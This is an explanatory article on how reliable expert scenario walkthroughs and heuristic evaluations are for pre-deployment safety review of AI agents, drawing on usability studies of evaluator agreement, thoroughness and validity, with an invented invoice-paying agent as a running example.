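# How Reliable Are Expert Scenario Walkthroughs for Judging AI Agent Safety Before Deployment?

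## What is an expert scenario walkthrough, and how is its reliability measured?

In an expert scenario walkthrough, people with relevant knowledge step through a described situation and judge what could fail at each step. They list the problems they expect without running the system, working from a specification, screen drawings or a plain description of what it is meant to do. Software designers have used this method since about 1990, mostly to check whether people will be able to use a product. A team about to release an AI agent can do the same, but must then decide how far to trust the list.

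An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. NIST, the US standards agency, refers to "agents capable of autonomous actions" in its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people supervise agents, describes agents that take a single prompt, work out the goal, plan, act and return finished work. The actions matter most in a safety review because a mistake such as a wrong payment can take effect before anyone sees it, whereas a reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong sentence.

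Evidence about an agent's safety can also come from red-teaming, which means running the system and trying to make it fail, and from field data, which are records of how it behaved in real use. Red-teaming requires a working system, and field data require one that people already rely on. Testing well also takes a lot of expertise and effort. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Agent Safety Testing*, testers need to know both the attacks that work on language models and the domain the agent works in, and a single team may not know both. They cannot try every combination of tools, parameters and prompts, and they have to test again as the underlying model and the tools change.

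A walkthrough needs a document, a few people and some hours. Sears (1997), in *Heuristic Walkthroughs*, wrote that such inspections are popular because they take little training, are quick, can be used at any stage of development and need no test users. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) gives much the same reasons and adds that inspectors don't need fully working software. This is particularly useful for safety, because a team can discover that an agent should not have a payment tool before anyone has given it one. The findings may then go into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

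### The cognitive walkthrough and heuristic evaluation

The cognitive walkthrough has the most exact procedure of these methods. The textbook chapter *Cognitive Walkthrough* (2014) traces it to a theory that people often learn a product by exploring it and not by taking a course. Its inventors had in mind machines that people walk up to and use, such as museum kiosks and cash machines. Before the session an organiser describes the typical user, chooses some tasks and writes out, for each task, the correct sequence of actions and the system's response to each one. The reviewers then follow the sequence. At every action they ask four questions, which Cathleen Wharton and colleagues set out in a practitioner's guide in 1994. In paraphrase:

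1. Will the user be aiming at the right result at this point?
2. Will the user notice that the right action is on offer?
3. Will the user connect that action with the result they are after?
4. Once they have taken the action, will the user see that it brought them closer to finishing the task?

For each question, the reviewers try to tell a believable story in which the user succeeds. If they cannot, they record a problem and the reason for it. The chapter gives the example of an elderly person who is new to the web and wants to change the search engine in Chrome. The user has to open a menu behind three small horizontal bars in the corner of the window. Such a user would probably look for a menu under the title bar, where older programs kept it, so the reviewers cannot tell a believable success story for that step.

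The full procedure is slow. *The Streamlined Cognitive Walkthrough Method* (Spencer, 2000) describes trying it at Microsoft on a programming tool with a design team of 50 to 100 people. The developers did not find it useful. They were short of time, started redesigning the product during the session and defended their own specifications. Spencer banned designing and defending, merged the first three questions into one (will the user know what to do at this step?) and had the team write down nothing for steps that passed. He accepted that, logically, fewer questions would probably turn up fewer problems per step. He also advised the session's leader to call each finding a potential problem, because an analysis on paper is less definitive than a usability test, in which researchers watch real users attempt tasks and record where they have trouble. The advice was partly diplomatic, but it is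 also accurate, since each finding is a prediction.

In a heuristic evaluation, reviewers inspect an interface against a short list of principles. The most widely used list is Jakob Nielsen's set of ten, which includes keeping users informed about what the system is doing and preventing errors. The reviewers have no prescribed task or correct path, so they can examine the whole product. *Cognitive Walkthrough* acknowledges that its own method is narrower, since it concentrates on how easily people learn a product and usually covers only a few tasks. But a cognitive walkthrough shows reviewers why a particular step fails. They learn less about what happens after a user strays from the correct path, because the organiser wrote down only that path.

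### Applying the method to an agent

Of the published methods that resemble a walkthrough of an AI agent, the closest is heuristic evaluation. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws 14 principles from 106 research papers, including that users should always be able to override an agent and that designers should work hardest to prevent the most serious errors. Three evaluators applied the principles to nine agents already on the market, spending about an hour and a half per agent, and rated each principle from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). ChatGPT averaged +1.14 and the companion service Character.ai −0.36. However, the evaluators used the running agents, first as newcomers and then as returning users, rather than reviewing them on paper. Each cell in the published grid also holds only one evaluator's rating, so the grid doesn't show whether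 another evaluator would have given the same one.

The Australian government's National AI Centre publishes paper exercises. In *Test your scenario* (2026), three to five people spend an hour discussing a fictional AI failure, such as a chatbot that starts to mislead customers, while a facilitator introduces new complications. The facilitator's instructions are to steer the discussion away from how the AI works and towards accountability and decisions, so the exercise examines the organisation more than the system. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), specialists write seven complete risk scenarios for each family of risks, a language model expands them, and the resulting 1,072 scenarios are used to test agents. The experts choose what to test, but failures are judged by how the agent behaves. In *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* (2025), an AI reviews an ordinary interface rather than an agent.

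None of these works applies the four questions to an agent's steps. The adaptation below is an illustration, and nobody has validated it as a method.

Take an invented agent that pays a company's suppliers. It reads invoices from an email inbox, matches each one to an order, looks up the supplier's record and makes the payment. In the scenario, an invoice arrives from a familiar supplier, for an expected amount, with changed bank details. The supplier may have switched banks, or a fraudster may have sent the message. The correct action is to hold the payment and ask a clerk to phone the supplier on the number already on file. With the agent in the place of the user, the questions could lead a reviewer to notes like these:

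| Question about the agent | What a reviewer might write down |
|---|---|
| Will it be aiming at the right result? | Its instructions are to pay matched invoices by the due date. It may treat the new account number as a routine update and carry on. |
| Will it register that the right action is available? | The specification gives it tools to pay and to reject. The hold function appears only in the finance department's manual. |
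| Will it connect that action with the result? | It may try to verify the change by replying to the email, which reaches whoever sent the new details. |
| Will it be able to tell that the action worked? | A held invoice still shows as unpaid. When a reminder arrives, the agent may pay it as overdue. |

The notes are specific enough to act on, and a team could produce them in an afternoon from the specification alone. But this use fits the original method only loosely. Interface reviewers predict what a person will do in front of a screen, and they can draw on psychology and their own experience. Here, reviewers have to predict what software will do when it may act differently from one run to the next. *Synthetic Cognitive Walkthrough* reports this problem with a language model that was given the same task several times. On some runs it opened a profile icon and on others a review page, and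 neither had much to do with the task. A walkthrough that follows one path through the invoice scenario therefore covers only one of several things the agent might do.

Evaluators using other methods would examine the same invoice differently. A heuristic evaluator who starts from the principle of override would ask whether a clerk can stop a payment, whatever the invoice looks like, and might never think of the reply to the fraudster. A red team would send the agent a forged invoice and see where the money goes. An evaluator using field data would study the payment log and complaints from suppliers still waiting to be paid.

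### Agreement, thoroughness and validity

Suppose two reviewers have separately completed a walkthrough of the invoice agent. Before anyone relies on their lists, it must be established whether the reviewers agree, whether they found the failures that exist, and whether the failures they reported are real. Each question needs its own answer because a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to another. Reviewers who share a blind spot can agree completely and still miss the same failure. Two lists can also have nothing in common even though every failure on them is real.

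Suppose, for example, that an agent has 20 real failures. Reviewer A lists 10 problems, of which 6 are real. Reviewer B lists 8, of which 5 are real. Three problems appear on both lists, and all three are real.

Usability researchers call the tendency of reviewers to report different problems, even with the same method and the same system, the evaluator effect. Their usual measure of it is any-two agreement, the number of problems that two reviewers share divided by the number of different problems that the two report between them:

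$$\text{any-two agreement} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A and B are the two lists. The top of the fraction counts the items on both lists, and the bottom counts the items on either list, with shared items counted once. For the invoice agent, the bottom is 10 + 8 − 3 = 15, so agreement is 3/15, or 20%. With more than two reviewers, agreement is the average across all pairs (four reviewers make six pairs). The 20% is made up but plausible, since Sauro, in *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?*, found a median of 27% across 33 sets of results.

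To use the formula, someone must decide whether two entries describe the same problem. If A writes that the agent replies to a suspicious sender, and B writes that the agent has no independent way to check a supplier's identity, a judge could count these as one problem or two. One more match would raise the agreement between A and B to 4/14, or 29%, and one fewer would lower it to 2/16, or 12.5%. Sauro notes that only one of the studies he reviewed defined how problems were matched.

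Agreement involves no reference to the truth. For that, researchers use two measures that Sears defined. Thoroughness is the share of the real problems that a review finds, and validity is the share of the reported problems that turn out to be real. With P for the problems reported and R for the real ones:

$$\text{thoroughness} = \frac{|P \cap R|}{|R|} \qquad\qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|P \cap R|}{|P|}$$

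Readers who know information retrieval will recognise recall and precision. A real problem that the review did not report is a miss, and it lowers thoroughness. A false alarm, a reported problem that causes no trouble when the predicted situation occurs, lowers validity. The two reviewers of the invoice agent come out as follows:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Both lists merged |
|---|---|---|---|
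| Problems reported | 10 | 8 | 15 |
| Of these, real | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| False alarms | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Misses (of 20) | 14 | 15 | 12 |
| Thoroughness | 30% | 25% | 40% |
| Validity | 60% | 62.5% | 53% |

B's review adds two real failures and three false alarms to A's. Thoroughness rises from 30% to 40%, though both reviewers still miss twelve failures. Validity falls because the reviewers found some of the same real failures but none of the same false alarms.

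*Criteria For Evaluating Usability Evaluation Methods* (Hartson, Andre and Williges, 2003) multiplies the two measures, which penalises a method that does badly on either. Reviewer A scores 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, and the merged list about 0.21. This combined score suits a design team with a limited budget for repairs. It suits a safety decision less well, because it ignores how much harm each error does. A false alarm about the invoice agent may take up an hour of a developer's time, while a miss may send a year's payments to a thief. The measures also count every failure equally, whether it is a misspelt confirmation or an emptied account.

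### Correcting for chance

Reviewers do more than make lists. They also sort things into categories, for instance when they go through a fixed set of failures and mark each as severe or not. Two people who marked at random would still coincide quite often, so the bare percentage of matching answers flatters them. Chance-corrected agreement removes what guessing would produce. Its best-known form is Cohen's kappa:

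$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and p<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Lewis and Sauro's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* works through an invented case in which two researchers each answer 50 yes-or-no items about a product. Both answer yes on 25 items and no on 15, and they differ on 10, so they agree on 80%. But each answers yes 60% of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would both say yes on 36% of the items (0.6 × 0.6) and both say no on 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so they would agree on 52% by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining 48 points that the researchers achieved, which is 28/48, or 0.58. That is moderate by a common rule of thumb, but the estimate is imprecise with only 50 items, and its 95% confidence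 interval runs from 0.31 to 0.86.

Correcting for chance matters most when one answer dominates. In a real example from Lewis and Sauro, two people judged whether each of 52 customer comments was about a website's appearance. They agreed on 96% of them, mainly because 47 comments plainly were not. Chance alone would have produced 86% agreement, and kappa was 0.73. Safety reviews tend to be similarly lopsided, since most steps in most scenarios are harmless and reviewers can easily agree on those.

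Kappa does not work for lists of discovered problems, because it requires a count of the items that both reviewers rejected, and nobody can count the problems that neither reviewer thought of. If that count is set to zero, kappa for A and B is about −0.64, which would mean that they agreed much less than expected by chance. Researchers therefore still use any-two agreement for lists, although it does not correct for chance. A cognitive walkthrough of a ten-step scenario produces forty yes-or-no answers, for which kappa is suitable, and also a free list of problems, which calls for any-two agreement.

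### The unknown total

We can say that reviewer A found 30% of the failures only because the example assumes there are 20 in total. Before deployment, nobody has a full list of an agent's failures, and a team that had one would not need a walkthrough. Every measurement of thoroughness therefore relies on a substitute list of problems from some other source.

The most convenient benchmark is the merged list of everything the reviewers found, but it is badly misleading because it leaves out any problem they all missed. Sauro points out that a lone reviewer always scores 100% against such a list, and that two reviewers with no findings in common average 50%. For the invoice agent, the merged list has 15 entries and omits the 12 failures that both reviewers missed. Reviewer A's thoroughness against this list is 10/15, or 67%, more than double the true figure. Validity becomes 100% for every reviewer,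 because the list includes every problem they report.

Researchers can instead plant faults in a system and count how many the reviewers catch. The number of planted faults is known, but they may be easier or harder to spot than accidental ones. The standard comparison in usability research is a usability test, which is independent of the reviewers and records problems that users actually had. It also misses problems, because it covers only a handful of users doing tasks that the researchers chose.

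For an agent, the reviewers' findings are compared with the failures that a red team provokes and the incidents recorded in field data. Gaps in this evidence distort both thoroughness and validity. Suppose testers expose 10 of the invoice agent's 20 failures, and 4 of those 10 are on reviewer A's list. Measured thoroughness is then 4/10, or 40%, when the true figure is 30%. Measured validity is also 40%, when the true figure is 60%, because the testers missed 2 of A's real findings, which are then counted as false alarms. Measured thoroughness could just as easily have been too low, depending on whether the testers and the reviewer tend to notice the same things.

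Incidents also arrive late and cover only situations that have occurred. If neither a supplier nor a fraudster sends changed bank details in the agent's first year, the payment log cannot show whether the reviewer who warned about such changes was right.

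## Do two reviewers find the same problems?

Two reviewers usually find some of the same problems, but more of the problems they find are different. *The Evaluator Effect* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 2003) reviewed eleven studies of the cognitive walkthrough, heuristic evaluation and the thinking-aloud test, in which users say what they are thinking as they work. Of all the problems a pair of reviewers found, the average share that both found ranged from 5% to 65% across the studies. If two reviewers each listed ten problems, they would have about one in common at 5% and about eight at 65%.

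Hertzum and Jacobsen found the evaluator effect among both novice and experienced evaluators, for cosmetic and severe problems, and on simple and complex systems. None of the three methods did consistently better than the others. They did not find the effect surprising in heuristic evaluation, which is informal, but thought it notable that the cognitive walkthrough's strict procedure had not removed it.

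### Watching the same recordings

Reviewers working on paper might disagree only because each imagines a different user. Showing them all the same recording of real users can rule that out. *The evaluator effect in usability studies* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998) reports on four evaluators who separately analysed the same four videotaped sessions. Together they found 93 problems. Only 20% of these were found by all four evaluators, and 46% were found by only one.

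Each evaluator then picked the ten most severe problems from the full set of 93, including problems they had not detected themselves. No problem appeared on all four lists. Eleven appeared on more than one list, but four of these had each been detected by only one or two evaluators. A company that hired just one of these evaluators could easily have missed a problem that others considered among the most severe.

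The evaluators agreed somewhat more on severe problems. According to *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, a shorter report on the same study, 41% of the severe problems were found by all four evaluators and 22% by only one. More than half were still missed by at least one evaluator, though all four had watched the same tapes.

Four evaluators are not many, and two of them were beginners. CUE-9, a later study in the Comparative Usability Evaluation series, used 19 professionals, who had an average of 17 years' experience according to Userfocus' *If I mentioned the 'observer effect' in usability testing*. They watched recordings of five people using the website of U-Haul, a truck-rental company (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014, *What you get is what you see*). Nine watched sessions run by a moderator, and ten watched sessions that users had completed alone.

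In the moderated group, the average professional reported 33% of the problems that the nine reported between them, and 50% of those that at least one of the nine called serious or critical. The figures for the other group were 32% and 40%. All four percentages overstate the share of problems that the average professional found, because the benchmark is a merged list of reported problems and leaves out any that everyone missed. The professionals also disagreed about severity. Of the problems that several people reported, 24% in the moderated group and 30% in the other were rated critical by one professional and minor by another.

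*Usability Problem Description and the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing* (Capra, 2006) used much less material and a larger group. Capra sent 44 people a ten-minute recording of four users attempting one task on IMDb, the film database. Any-two agreement was 37% overall and 50% for severe problems. Judging by the figures in Sauro's compilation, the 21 practitioners agreed with one another no more than the 23 graduate students did.

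Capra compares the evaluator's work to medical diagnosis. Everyone sees the user hesitate, but each evaluator has to decide whether the hesitation matters, what caused it and whether other users would hesitate too. Experts who read the same log of an AI agent's actions have to make similar judgments. If the invoice agent emails a supplier twice, one expert may dismiss the second email as a quirk. Another may take it as a sign that the agent loses track of what it has already done, which would be worrying in an agent that makes payments.

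### How much agreement to expect

Sauro's compilation of 33 results is broader than the 2003 review. Its median agreement is 27%, and its range is wider, from 4% to 75%. The lowest figure comes from CUE-1, which Rolf Molich ran in 1998. Four teams independently evaluated the same desktop calendar program and reported 162 problems, only one of which all four teams found. Two of the teams reported 100 different problems between them and had two in common.

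Critics of the CUE studies pointed out that teams in most of them could choose their own methods, tasks and test users, so they were bound to report different problems. Molich replied that this is how usability work is really done. Sauro therefore looked separately at the studies in which all the evaluators watched the same participants, and found a median agreement of 59%.

That figure now looks too high. Three of the nine results behind it came from studies with only two evaluators per product, and all three were 59% or above. Sauro, Atkins and colleagues, in *Is What You See What You Get?*, added the two CUE-9 groups and reported that the average fell to 48%. However, 59% was a median and 48% appears to be a mean. The median fell to about 42%. The paper also reports a new study in which four researchers watched 16 people look for a flight on the United Airlines website. The table compares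 its result with some of the others.

| What the reviewers worked from | Any-two agreement |
|---|---|
| CUE-1: each team's own methods, tasks and users | 4% |
| Cognitive walkthrough by two analysts | 6% |
| Cognitive walkthrough by people new to the method | 17% |
| Heuristic evaluation, studies with at least 30 reviewers | 7% to 45% |
| CUE-9: the same recordings of five users | about 30% |
| Capra: the same ten-minute recording | 37% |
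| Sauro and colleagues: the same recordings of 16 users | 41% |
| Jacobsen and colleagues: the same four videotapes | 42% |

The 17% comes from *The evaluator effect during first-time use of the cognitive walkthrough technique* (Hertzum and Jacobsen, 1999). Both walkthrough figures in the table are low, but one comes from beginners and the other from a single pair of reviewers, so they are poor grounds for ranking the walkthrough below other methods.

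None of these people were reviewing an AI agent, so it is hard to say where on this scale such a review would fall. Reviewers working on paper have no recording to keep them to the same facts, which should push agreement below the figures at the bottom of the table. But they all get the same scenario and the same sequence of actions, which is more than the CUE-1 teams had. Agreement of 25% between two reviewers of an agent is ordinary and gives the team no particular reason to think it picked the wrong people.

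### Why reviewers differ

Hertzum and Jacobsen trace the effect to vagueness about the system's goals, the evaluation procedure, and what counts as a problem.

When nobody has settled what a system is for, reviewers test it on different tasks and judge it by different standards. In the flight study, the airline's page gave travel insurance a prominent place where one evaluator thought the flight details should be. That is a defect if the site exists to help passengers, but it may be a success if the site exists to sell insurance. The invoice agent's specification might likewise require it to pay suppliers promptly and to prevent fraud. A reviewer who cares most about promptness will try an invoice with a missing order number to see whether the agent gets stuck, while one thinking about fraud will try the invoice with changed bank details. Their lists of problems will barely overlap, though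 both have done the job properly. An organiser can prevent this by giving everyone the same scenario, but then the organiser alone chooses the scenario.

A vague procedure leads to anchoring, the tendency of a judgement to stay close to its starting point. One evaluator in the flight study noted that it was unclear why the site recommended certain flights. No participant had mentioned this, so the evaluator had recorded a personal reaction as a finding about users. The cognitive walkthrough gives reviewers four questions to ask at each step, but no method for answering them. If reviewers are asked whether the agent will hold a suspicious invoice, an accountant may start from what a careful clerk would do, and a security engineer from the last phishing attack on the company. Each is then likely to find several versions of the failure they already had in mind.

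When the criteria are vague, reviewers can list almost anything as a problem. Sauro and colleagues deliberately gave their evaluators no definition of a problem. The merged lists had 61 distinct entries, and the researchers removed 23 as suggestions or harmless observations. Agreement would have been about 36% instead of 41% if they had kept those entries. Reviewers of the invoice agent would face many borderline cases. The agent might hold a genuine invoice for three days, or pay the right amount but log the wrong reason. It might ask the clerk to confirm so many payments that the clerk stops reading the requests. One reviewer could list all of these as failures while another lists only payments to the wrong account, even if both expect the same behaviour from the agent.

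Writing down the team's goals, procedure and criteria before the review starts should remove some of the disagreement, but Hertzum and Jacobsen did not think anything could remove all of it.

### Who decides that two problems are the same?

Some of the measured disagreement depends on who compares the lists. One match changed the figure for reviewers A and B by several points, and a real study involves dozens of such decisions. The four evaluators in the flight study began with 119 entries and removed 18 duplicates within individual lists. They then merged entries across lists, which removed another 40 and produced all of the agreement in the final result.

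Some of the merges were easy, such as when two evaluators both noticed that the search filters reset after the user chose the first flight. A stricter judge might have rejected others. For example, the evaluators combined a complaint about a cluttered insurance page with a remark about where the flight details should go, because both concerned clutter on the same screen. Sauro and colleagues point out that broad descriptions match more easily than specific ones, so reviewers who write in general terms will seem to agree more.

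It can be hard to tell whether two reviewers have described the same problem. Two of Capra's evaluators were equally thorough by her count, and each wrote about 825 words, but one submitted nine descriptions of about 90 words each and the other submitted 50 that averaged 17 words. The first explained that a user got the wrong answer because she searched for films that two brothers had both written, when she wanted films in which both had acted. The second wrote only that the user had not noticed the categories for actor, writer and director. A judge needs to know the website or have watched the recording to see that these describe the same event.

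Hornbæk and Frøkjær tested whether measured agreement between evaluators depends on who decides which problems are the same. Fifty novices ran usability tests and then matched the problems they found, first individually and then in teams. Ten experts in human-computer interaction matched the same problems independently. Agreement between evaluators was about 40%, and the evaluator effect was similar whoever did the matching. However, the individuals, teams and experts disagreed fundamentally about which problems were the same.

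The same two researchers also compared matching techniques in *Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions* (2008). They had 52 novices group the same set of problem descriptions, each using one of four techniques. One technique, for example, was to group problems with similar solutions. The techniques produced different numbers of groups, with different problems in them. Hornbæk and Frøkjær concluded from their work with the 50 novices that researchers should stop assuming that a correct matching exists.

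The evaluator effect persisted when the judge changed, but these results cast doubt on treating a problem as confirmed because it appears on both reviewers' lists. For example, reviewer A listed the reply to a suspicious sender, and reviewer B listed the missing identity check. A judge who groups problems by their solution might merge the two, because requiring a clerk to phone the number on file would address both. A judge who groups them by cause might separate them, because one is a bad decision by the agent and the other is a missing tool. The first judge would report one problem confirmed by two reviewers, while the second would report two problems, each found by one reviewer.

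### When disagreement helps

Many practitioners do not consider the evaluator effect much of a defect. Sauro suggests that agreement may not be the goal, because a usability test is meant to improve the product and people with different perspectives notice more. Nielsen and Molich (1990) had reached a similar position in *Heuristic evaluation of user interfaces*. Individual evaluators in their experiments found only 20% to 51% of the problems, so they recommended pooling the work of several people, which helps because reviewers find different problems.

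This is a good argument when the goal is to find problems. A team that wants to know what to fix in the invoice agent should be pleased if the accountant and the security engineer report different failures, because every additional real failure is worth knowing about and false alarms do little harm by comparison.

A verdict that the agent is safe enough to release relies on something else, namely what the reviewers did not find. Variety between reviewers is a weakness here, because it means that one reviewer's silence about a failure says little about whether the failure exists. A simple calculation gives an idea of how little. Say there is a 50% chance that the agent would pay the fraudster. Say also that a reviewer notices this failure half the time when it exists, and never reports it when it does not. Half is about the rate at which the professionals in CUE-9's moderated group reported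 problems that someone in their group considered serious. If the reviewer reports nothing, the probability that the failure exists is:

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{(0.5 \times 0.5) + (0.5 \times 1)} = \frac{1}{3}$$

A clean review has lowered the risk from 50% to 33%, hardly enough to justify giving the agent access to a bank account. The true reduction may be smaller, because the CUE-9 rate is a favorable estimate.

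Disagreement about severity also makes verdicts less reliable. In CUE-9, about a quarter of the problems that several professionals reported were rated critical by one of them and minor by another. If a company released an agent only when reviewers reported no critical problems, the same agent could pass with one reviewer and fail with another, even if both had noticed the same problem.

A pooled list from varied reviewers is still better support for a release than one person's list, because it probably misses fewer failures. But if two competent reviewers have each found serious, real failures that the other missed, a third would probably find more, and the team should assume that its search is unfinished.

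## How many real problems do expert reviews miss or invent?

How much an expert review misses depends heavily on what the reviewers can examine. Of two beginners who worked from a written specification, one missed 87% of the problems they could have predicted and the other missed all of them. Eight professional teams that reviewed a working website collectively missed 35% of the problems that nine other teams found through user testing, though chance could account for most of that gap. A walkthrough of an AI agent resembles both cases in some ways.

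### Two reviewers and a specification

*A Tale of Two Critics* (Jacobsen and John, 1999) followed two people who each learned the cognitive walkthrough from written guides and applied it to the Builder, a program for assembling multimedia science lessons. No running version of the specified system existed yet, so they worked from a 44-page specification with 37 figures, plus a printed sample lesson. One was a computer science researcher who had worked as a programmer, and the other managed a department's computers while studying software engineering. They worked separately, kept diaries, and spent 22 and 25 hours on the analysis itself.

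The programmer reported 46 problems and the manager 7. Only three appeared on both lists, which gives the 6% agreement for two analysts in the table above. Each reviewer also named the three problems that most needed fixing, and they chose none of the same ones.

After developers had built the system, eight users tried it while thinking aloud, and five evaluators found 103 problems in the recordings. The reviewers could fairly have predicted only 52 of them. Of the rest, 23 arose where developers had departed from the specification, 14 involved details the specification did not include, and 14 came from bugs, quirks such as slow scrolling, and users who did the tasks carelessly.

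Most of the reviewers' own predictions were just as hard to check. The programmer made 46 predictions, of which 31 were about features that the developers had changed or not yet built, and one was based on a misreading. The table shows the outcomes of the other 14.

| | Programmer | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 46 | 7 |
| Predictions that the tests could have confirmed | 14 | 1 |
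| Confirmed precisely | 3 | 0 |
| Confirmed vaguely | 3 | 0 |
| False alarms | 2 | 1 |
| Unresolved, because no user tried the function | 6 | 0 |
| Misses, out of 52 | 45 (87%) | 52 (100%) |

The programmer caught 7 of the 52 observed problems, a thoroughness of 13%. Users tested eight of his predictions and confirmed six, a validity of 75%, although eight predictions are too few for that percentage to mean much. One of the six was vague and matched two observed problems, which is why he caught seven. A team that checked such a list and found most of it correct might trust the reviewer and wrongly assume that there was little else to find.

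The 13% figure counts only problems that a reviewer could have foreseen. The tests found 103 problems in all, and measured against that total, the programmer's thoroughness was about 7%. The lower figure is more relevant to a decision to deploy, because problems that reviewers could not have foreseen still do harm. For example, the invoice agent might pay a thief because a developer changed a tool after the review.

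None of the programmer's six confirmed predictions was of a severe problem. Jacobsen and John called a problem severe if a user gave up, failed to reach a goal within three minutes, or ran into a system crash. The six mostly concerned menus and the wording of a dialog box, which developers could easily have fixed later.

### Where the misses came from

Jacobsen and John traced each missed problem to the point in the walkthrough where the reviewer lost the chance to find it. The percentages below are shares of causes rather than problems, because the same problem could come up at several steps.

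| Why the reviewer missed the problem | Programmer | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| No scenario covered the task | 18% | 45% |
| He recorded a different problem at the same step | 29% | 4% |
| He gave no written answer to the question | 22% | 13% |
| He judged that the user would succeed | 19% | 9% |
| The problem was too general to belong to one step | 6% | 19% |
| He wrote a wrong or incomplete sequence of actions | 6% | 9% |

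The manager missed more problems through his choice of tasks than at any later step. He wrote eleven short tasks by going through the specification heading by heading, and they covered only 17 of the 74 functions that Jacobsen and John counted. The programmer built three long scenarios, two of them from the sample lesson, and covered 41. His third scenario included errors and recovery from them, to make up for the method's focus on the correct path. He had read roughly a dozen papers, several of which warned that the choice of scenario was crucial. The manager had read only the practitioner's guide, because the programmer had recommended that future reviewers read nothing else.

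However, better scenarios would not have made the two reviewers' lists match, because the lists differed even on the 14 functions that both reviewers covered. The programmer found eight problems in those functions and the manager found four, with only one in common.

The next stage, turning scenarios into sequences of actions, caused few missed problems. At least one reviewer found a problem in each of seven shared functions, and for six of these the two reviewers had written equivalent sequences. For the seventh, the manager wrote the wrong steps for creating a new lesson and so never reached a problem that the programmer found.

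Much more went wrong when the reviewers answered the four questions. For example, the button for adding a glossary entry was labeled "Gloss". The programmer thought users would not understand the label, while the manager thought they would know it from experience. Both had described their imaginary user in only a line or two, which gave them little basis for judging. Jacobsen and John suspect that each reviewer relied on his own habits instead.

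Tedium made the reviews worse. The programmer left 11% of the actions blank in the first third of his scenarios and 63% in the last third. The manager copied stock answers from the guide, and all 37 of his success stories for the fourth question were identical.

The programmer's most frequent mistake, and the easiest to overlook, was to write down one problem at a step and miss another at the same step. For example, he objected that the command for adding a page was in the Edit menu, where nobody would look for it. A user didn't mind the menu but was annoyed that the command had no keyboard shortcut. A reviewer of the invoice agent could easily make the same mistake. They might note that the agent may accept the new bank details as a routine update, but not ask whether it might also overwrite the old account number, which the clerk would need for an investigation.

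Even careful reviewers could not have found the problems caused by gaps in the specification. For instance, they could not have learned from it that deleting a page left the page's glossary entries in place, or that each page could have only one entry in the table of contents. An agent's specification is likely to have more such gaps, because developers can list the agent's tools but not everything the underlying model will do with them.

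These case studies cover two people, both new to the method, reviewing one unusual program. The account is an unpublished draft that Jacobsen and John had submitted to a journal. The 87% and 100% are therefore poor estimates of how much reviewers usually miss. The causes of the misses are better evidence, because the diaries and worksheets document them step by step and none is specific to software for science lessons.

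### Seventeen teams and a hotel website

CUE-4, another of the Comparative Usability Evaluation studies, had far stronger reviewers and a finished product. Seventeen professional teams assessed the New York Hotel Pennsylvania's booking website, which had been in daily use for about a year. Eight did expert reviews and nine ran usability tests. Each team chose its own way of working and could report up to 50 problems.

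Molich and Dumas (2008), in *Comparative usability evaluation (CUE-4)*, counted 340 different issues in the teams' reports. Only nine appeared in more than half of the reports. Another 205 appeared in only one report each, and 61 of those were serious or critical. Molich and Dumas saw no practical difference between the results of expert reviews and usability tests, and could not prove that the expert reviews had missed problems or raised false alarms.

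In *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*, Lauesen and Musgrove (2005) went through the reports from the same 17 teams and counted 145 distinct problems. Musgrove, who did the sorting, merged similar complaints freely. If two teams complained of black text on dark green, but on different screens, she counted one problem, because a careful developer who heard about either would fix both. In her count, 37% of the problems (54 of 145) were each reported by only one team, compared with 60% in Molich and Dumas's count. So here too, part of the apparent disagreement between teams depends on who does the matching.

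Of the 145 problems, 72 came up in both expert reviews and usability tests. Another 39 came up only in the tests, and 34 only in the reviews. Measured against the tests, the reviews found 65% of the real problems (thoroughness, 72 of 111), and 68% of the problems they reported were real (validity, 72 of 106).

Both figures pool the findings of eight teams. A company that hired one of these teams would have received reports of at most 50 problems and missed far more than 35%. If the reviews are taken as the standard instead, nine teams of professional testers missed 34 of 106 problems, or 32%.

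### What chance alone would produce

Lauesen and Musgrove asked how often the two methods would seem to differ if there were no difference between them. Suppose that five of the 17 teams report a certain problem, and that the method has no influence on which five. Those five are then effectively a random selection from the nine testing teams and eight review teams.

There are 6,188 ways to choose five bowls out of 17. In 126 of them, all five belong to testing teams, so there is a 2% chance that the problem will look like something the reviews missed. More generally, if *n* teams report a problem, the probability that exactly *u* of them are testing teams is:

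$$P(u) = \frac{\binom{9}{u}\binom{8}{n-u}}{\binom{17}{n}}$$

One problem on the list had five reports, four from testing teams and one from a review team. The probability of that split arising by chance is 16.3%, so it is only weak evidence that tests are better at finding this problem.

Problems reported only once matter most here. However good the reviewers are, such a problem always counts as a miss for the reviews if a testing team reported it, or as a false alarm if a review team did. Of the 73 problems that only one method found, 54 were reported only once.

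Lauesen and Musgrove's expected counts add up to about 37 problems that only the tests would find by chance, and 31 that only the reviews would find, if the methods were equally good. The actual numbers were 39 and 34. If all 17 teams had run usability tests and someone had then split them into groups of nine and eight, the groups would have appeared to miss and invent problems at much the same rate.

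The calculation does not prove that the methods are equal, because most problems had only a few reports and a moderate difference could have escaped notice. Five problems also came so disproportionately from testing teams that chance would have produced only about two like them. Lauesen and Musgrove accept that tests may have been better at finding a couple of the five.

Lauesen and Musgrove did find one significant difference between the review and testing teams, in how they rated severity. Among the problems that only one team rated as a task failure, 20 came from review teams and 11 from testing teams. If there were no real difference, the chance of a count that low for the testing teams would be 3.8%. Lauesen and Musgrove think the reviewers judged their one-off findings more harshly. This doesn't surprise them, because an expert can hardly tell how serious a problem will be for an ordinary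 user.

### Which study is closer to an agent review?

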